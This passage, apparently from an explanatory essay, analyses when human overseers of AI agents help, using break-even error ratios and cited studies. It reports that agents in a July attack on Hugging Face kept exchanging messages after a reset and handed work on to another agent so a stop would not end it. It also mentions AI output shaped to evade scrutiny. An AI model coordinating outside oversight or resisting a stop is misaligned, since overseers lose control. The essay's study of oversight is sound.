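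*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how training could distort an overseer's view even if the AI plans no deception. Developers often train and evaluate systems using signs of approval from users. If tired overseers approve whatever has a confident, easily skimmed summary, training on those approvals will produce more such summaries, which are harder to scrutinise. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop but don't show that it has happened. It is one of their replies to people who expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, since the training meant to align the AI may depend on the same tired overseers.

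When an AI can influence what its overseers see, the overseers are likely to do worse than the judges and radiologists did. That is a poor reason to remove the overseers, because the same influence makes the AI's apparent record of success less trustworthy. A better response is to keep logs that the AI cannot edit.

### New cases that resemble old ones

In Recht's account, statistical formulas do well when the future resembles the past. The bail algorithm met this condition fairly well because it scored the same kinds of defendants under the same rules for several years. AI agents are harder to test in advance. Developers build them for tasks that nobody has specified step by step, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can therefore list all the ways they might fail. OpenAI says that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. The long-running model it described failed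 in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access while it built new tests.

Unfamiliar tasks make it easier for an overseer to be useful. Suppose an AI is 99% accurate on familiar tasks and 80% accurate on new ones. To break even, an overseer must be 99 times as likely to stop a wrong action as a right one on familiar tasks, but only 4 times as likely on new ones. Suppose also that she stops 40% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones, and that 50 out of 1,000 tasks are new. On the new tasks, she stops 4 of the 10 errors and 2 of the 40 right actions, a net gain. On the other 950, she stops about 4 errors and 47 right actions, a net loss. She should therefore concentrate on the new tasks, if she can recognise them.

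An overseer may find new tasks as hard as the AI does. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did not outperform the AI alone on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike the AI's training data. Recht observes that if outcomes are completely different from past experience, the clinician and the formula are both stuck. The merchants who did well with new car parts could ask the manufacturers, and the people who beat KataGo had learned an attack that a computer discovered. An overseer needs a comparable source of knowledge to do better than the AI on new tasks.

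### Errors of similar cost

Leli and Filskov scored each group by how many records it classified correctly, so missing a case of brain damage counted the same as wrongly diagnosing one. Weighting the errors equally is convenient when neither is much worse than the other, but it is a bad guide to overseeing an agent that could delete a company's records. Failing to stop the deletion could be much worse than stopping the agent needlessly, which may waste an hour of work.

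To allow for this, let a missed error do *C* times as much harm as a needless stop. As before, *e* is the AI's error rate, and *s* and *f* are the shares of wrong and right actions that the overseer stops. Measured in needless stops, the harm she prevents per action is *e·s·C*, and the harm she causes is (1 − *e*)·*f*. She does more good than harm if

*s/f* > (1 − *e*)/(*e·C*)

This is the earlier break-even ratio divided by *C*. The table applies it to an AI that makes one error in 1,000 actions.

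| Harm from a missed error, in needless stops | Break-even ratio | Highest tolerable *f* when *s* is 40% | Share of her stops that must be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.04% | 50% |
| 10 | About 100 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 100 | About 10 | 4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | About 1 | 40% | 0.1% |

If a missed error and a needless stop are equally bad, almost no human overseer could help such an accurate AI. If a missed error is 100 times as bad, a fairly ordinary overseer could. For example, if she stops 40% of bad actions and 3% of good ones, then in 100,000 actions she will stop 40 of the 100 bad ones and 2,997 of the 99,900 good ones. Nearly 99% of her interventions are mistakes, yet she prevents as much harm as 4,000 needless stops would cause, and makes only 2,997. In a study that counted only correct decisions, she would appear to make the results much worse.

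In the last row, even someone who stopped actions at random would do no harm on balance, but only because wrongly allowing an action is so much worse than wrongly blocking one. Blocking every action would then be slightly better than allowing every action, so the AI shouldn't be acting freely.

The calculation depends on which errors the overseer catches. If she notices misspelled file names but misses the deletion of a database, *C* is only the harm from the misspelled names. Higher stakes don't automatically justify human control, because an AI that took the harm from errors into account could apply the same standard itself. In the third row, it would hold back from any action with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. Recht's argument for statistical rules works with any agreed scoring of errors, including one that counts some errors as much worse than others. The overseer improves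 on the AI's own caution only if she has information the AI lacks, or if the AI misjudges the danger or gives it too little weight.

Averages can also mislead when a single error is irreversible. A planner who badly over-orders one product can make up the loss on others. But if an action has a one in 1,000 chance of ruining a company, taking it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of ruining the company, which would then lose the profits expected from later actions.

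### Replacing an answer or stopping an action

A physician who rejects a language model's diagnosis has to supply another, which may also be wrong. But an overseer who correctly suspects that an agent will cause harm can prevent it by stopping the agent, even if she doesn't know what it should do instead. She may therefore be able to help on tasks she couldn't do herself.

She may also be able to pause the agent and decide later. After the problems with its long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions, because steps that look acceptable separately can add up to something the user would not have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. If a needless pause does a tenth as much harm as a needless stop, the break-even ratio falls by a factor of ten, from about 10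 to about 1 in the example with a *C* of 100. This assumes that the user then makes the right choice about whether to resume, since the pauses achieve nothing if she always resumes.

Stopping an AI agent can cause harm, although the off-switch game assigns shutdown a value of zero. An agent halted halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave staff unable to use either the old system or the new one. If the agent has already sent a message or published a file, stopping it won't undo that.

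A stop also has to reach everything that is continuing the work. Before the attack on Hugging Face, agents had been leaving messages for one another on a shared internal system. Their activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and moved to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on July 7. Within a day of the first runs that Wijk and colleagues could trace, agents were exchanging messages again. One agent later passed its notes to another that had the same exercise and a much larger budget, so stopping the first agent would not have ended the project.

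### Less time, less understanding and no feedback

People who oversee AI agents may also be worse at their job than the people in the earlier cases were at theirs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an account in which an overseer is effective only if she has the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A company can give her that power by installing a stop button, but knowledge and self-control are harder to provide.

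Radiologists spent an average of 154 seconds on an X-ray without the model's predictions. At that pace, checking 1,000 of an agent's actions would take about 43 hours, and checking them in an eight-hour day would leave 29 seconds for each. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. An overseer who approves everything has an *s* and an *f* of zero. She adds no errors, but her employer may wrongly believe it has a safeguard. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case expect this pressure to grow, because review capacity is unlikely to keep up with the volume of AI output and people scrutinise a system less as they come to trust it.

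The output is also harder to understand. The physicians in the vignette trials could read the whole case in a few minutes. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and are often reasonable, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests are incomplete.

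The investigation of the July attack shows how much difficulty specialists can have, even after the event. Three of them spent six days on about 1,300 transcripts, most of which were very long, with many running to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators say they had to defer substantially to the agents and did not notice some of the agents' mistakes for some time. But they also say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help.

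Practice may not solve the problem, because overseeing a system gives people fewer chances to do the underlying work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this "irony of automation" to AI agents. Their evidence that AI use weakens people's skills is suggestive, but some of it comes from users' own accounts and from early studies of tasks such as essay writing, which did not measure overrides. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine's user only has to judge a result, whereas an overseer has to authorise actions while a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference between the tasks is a good reason to expect overseers to struggle,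 but it doesn't show that they can't learn.

Quiz players learned which AI teammates to trust, but they could see whether the answers were right. An overseer who blocks an action may never learn whether it would have done harm, and if she approves a bad one, the damage may appear months later or in somebody else's system. If an AI makes one error in 1,000 actions, she would need to oversee about 50,000 actions to encounter 50 errors, and someone else would have to find the ones she missed.

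Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Fifty planted errors would be enough to estimate a catch rate of 40% to within about 14 percentage points. Planted errors would also give the overseer some of the feedback that the job lacks, though they may be easier to spot than errors an AI has concealed. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and regularly do the work without AI. They warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

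The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that rules on human oversight should require a demonstrated ability to override the system. Planted errors could help test this ability. But an overseer who stopped every action would catch every planted error, so a useful test would also have to count the good actions she blocked.
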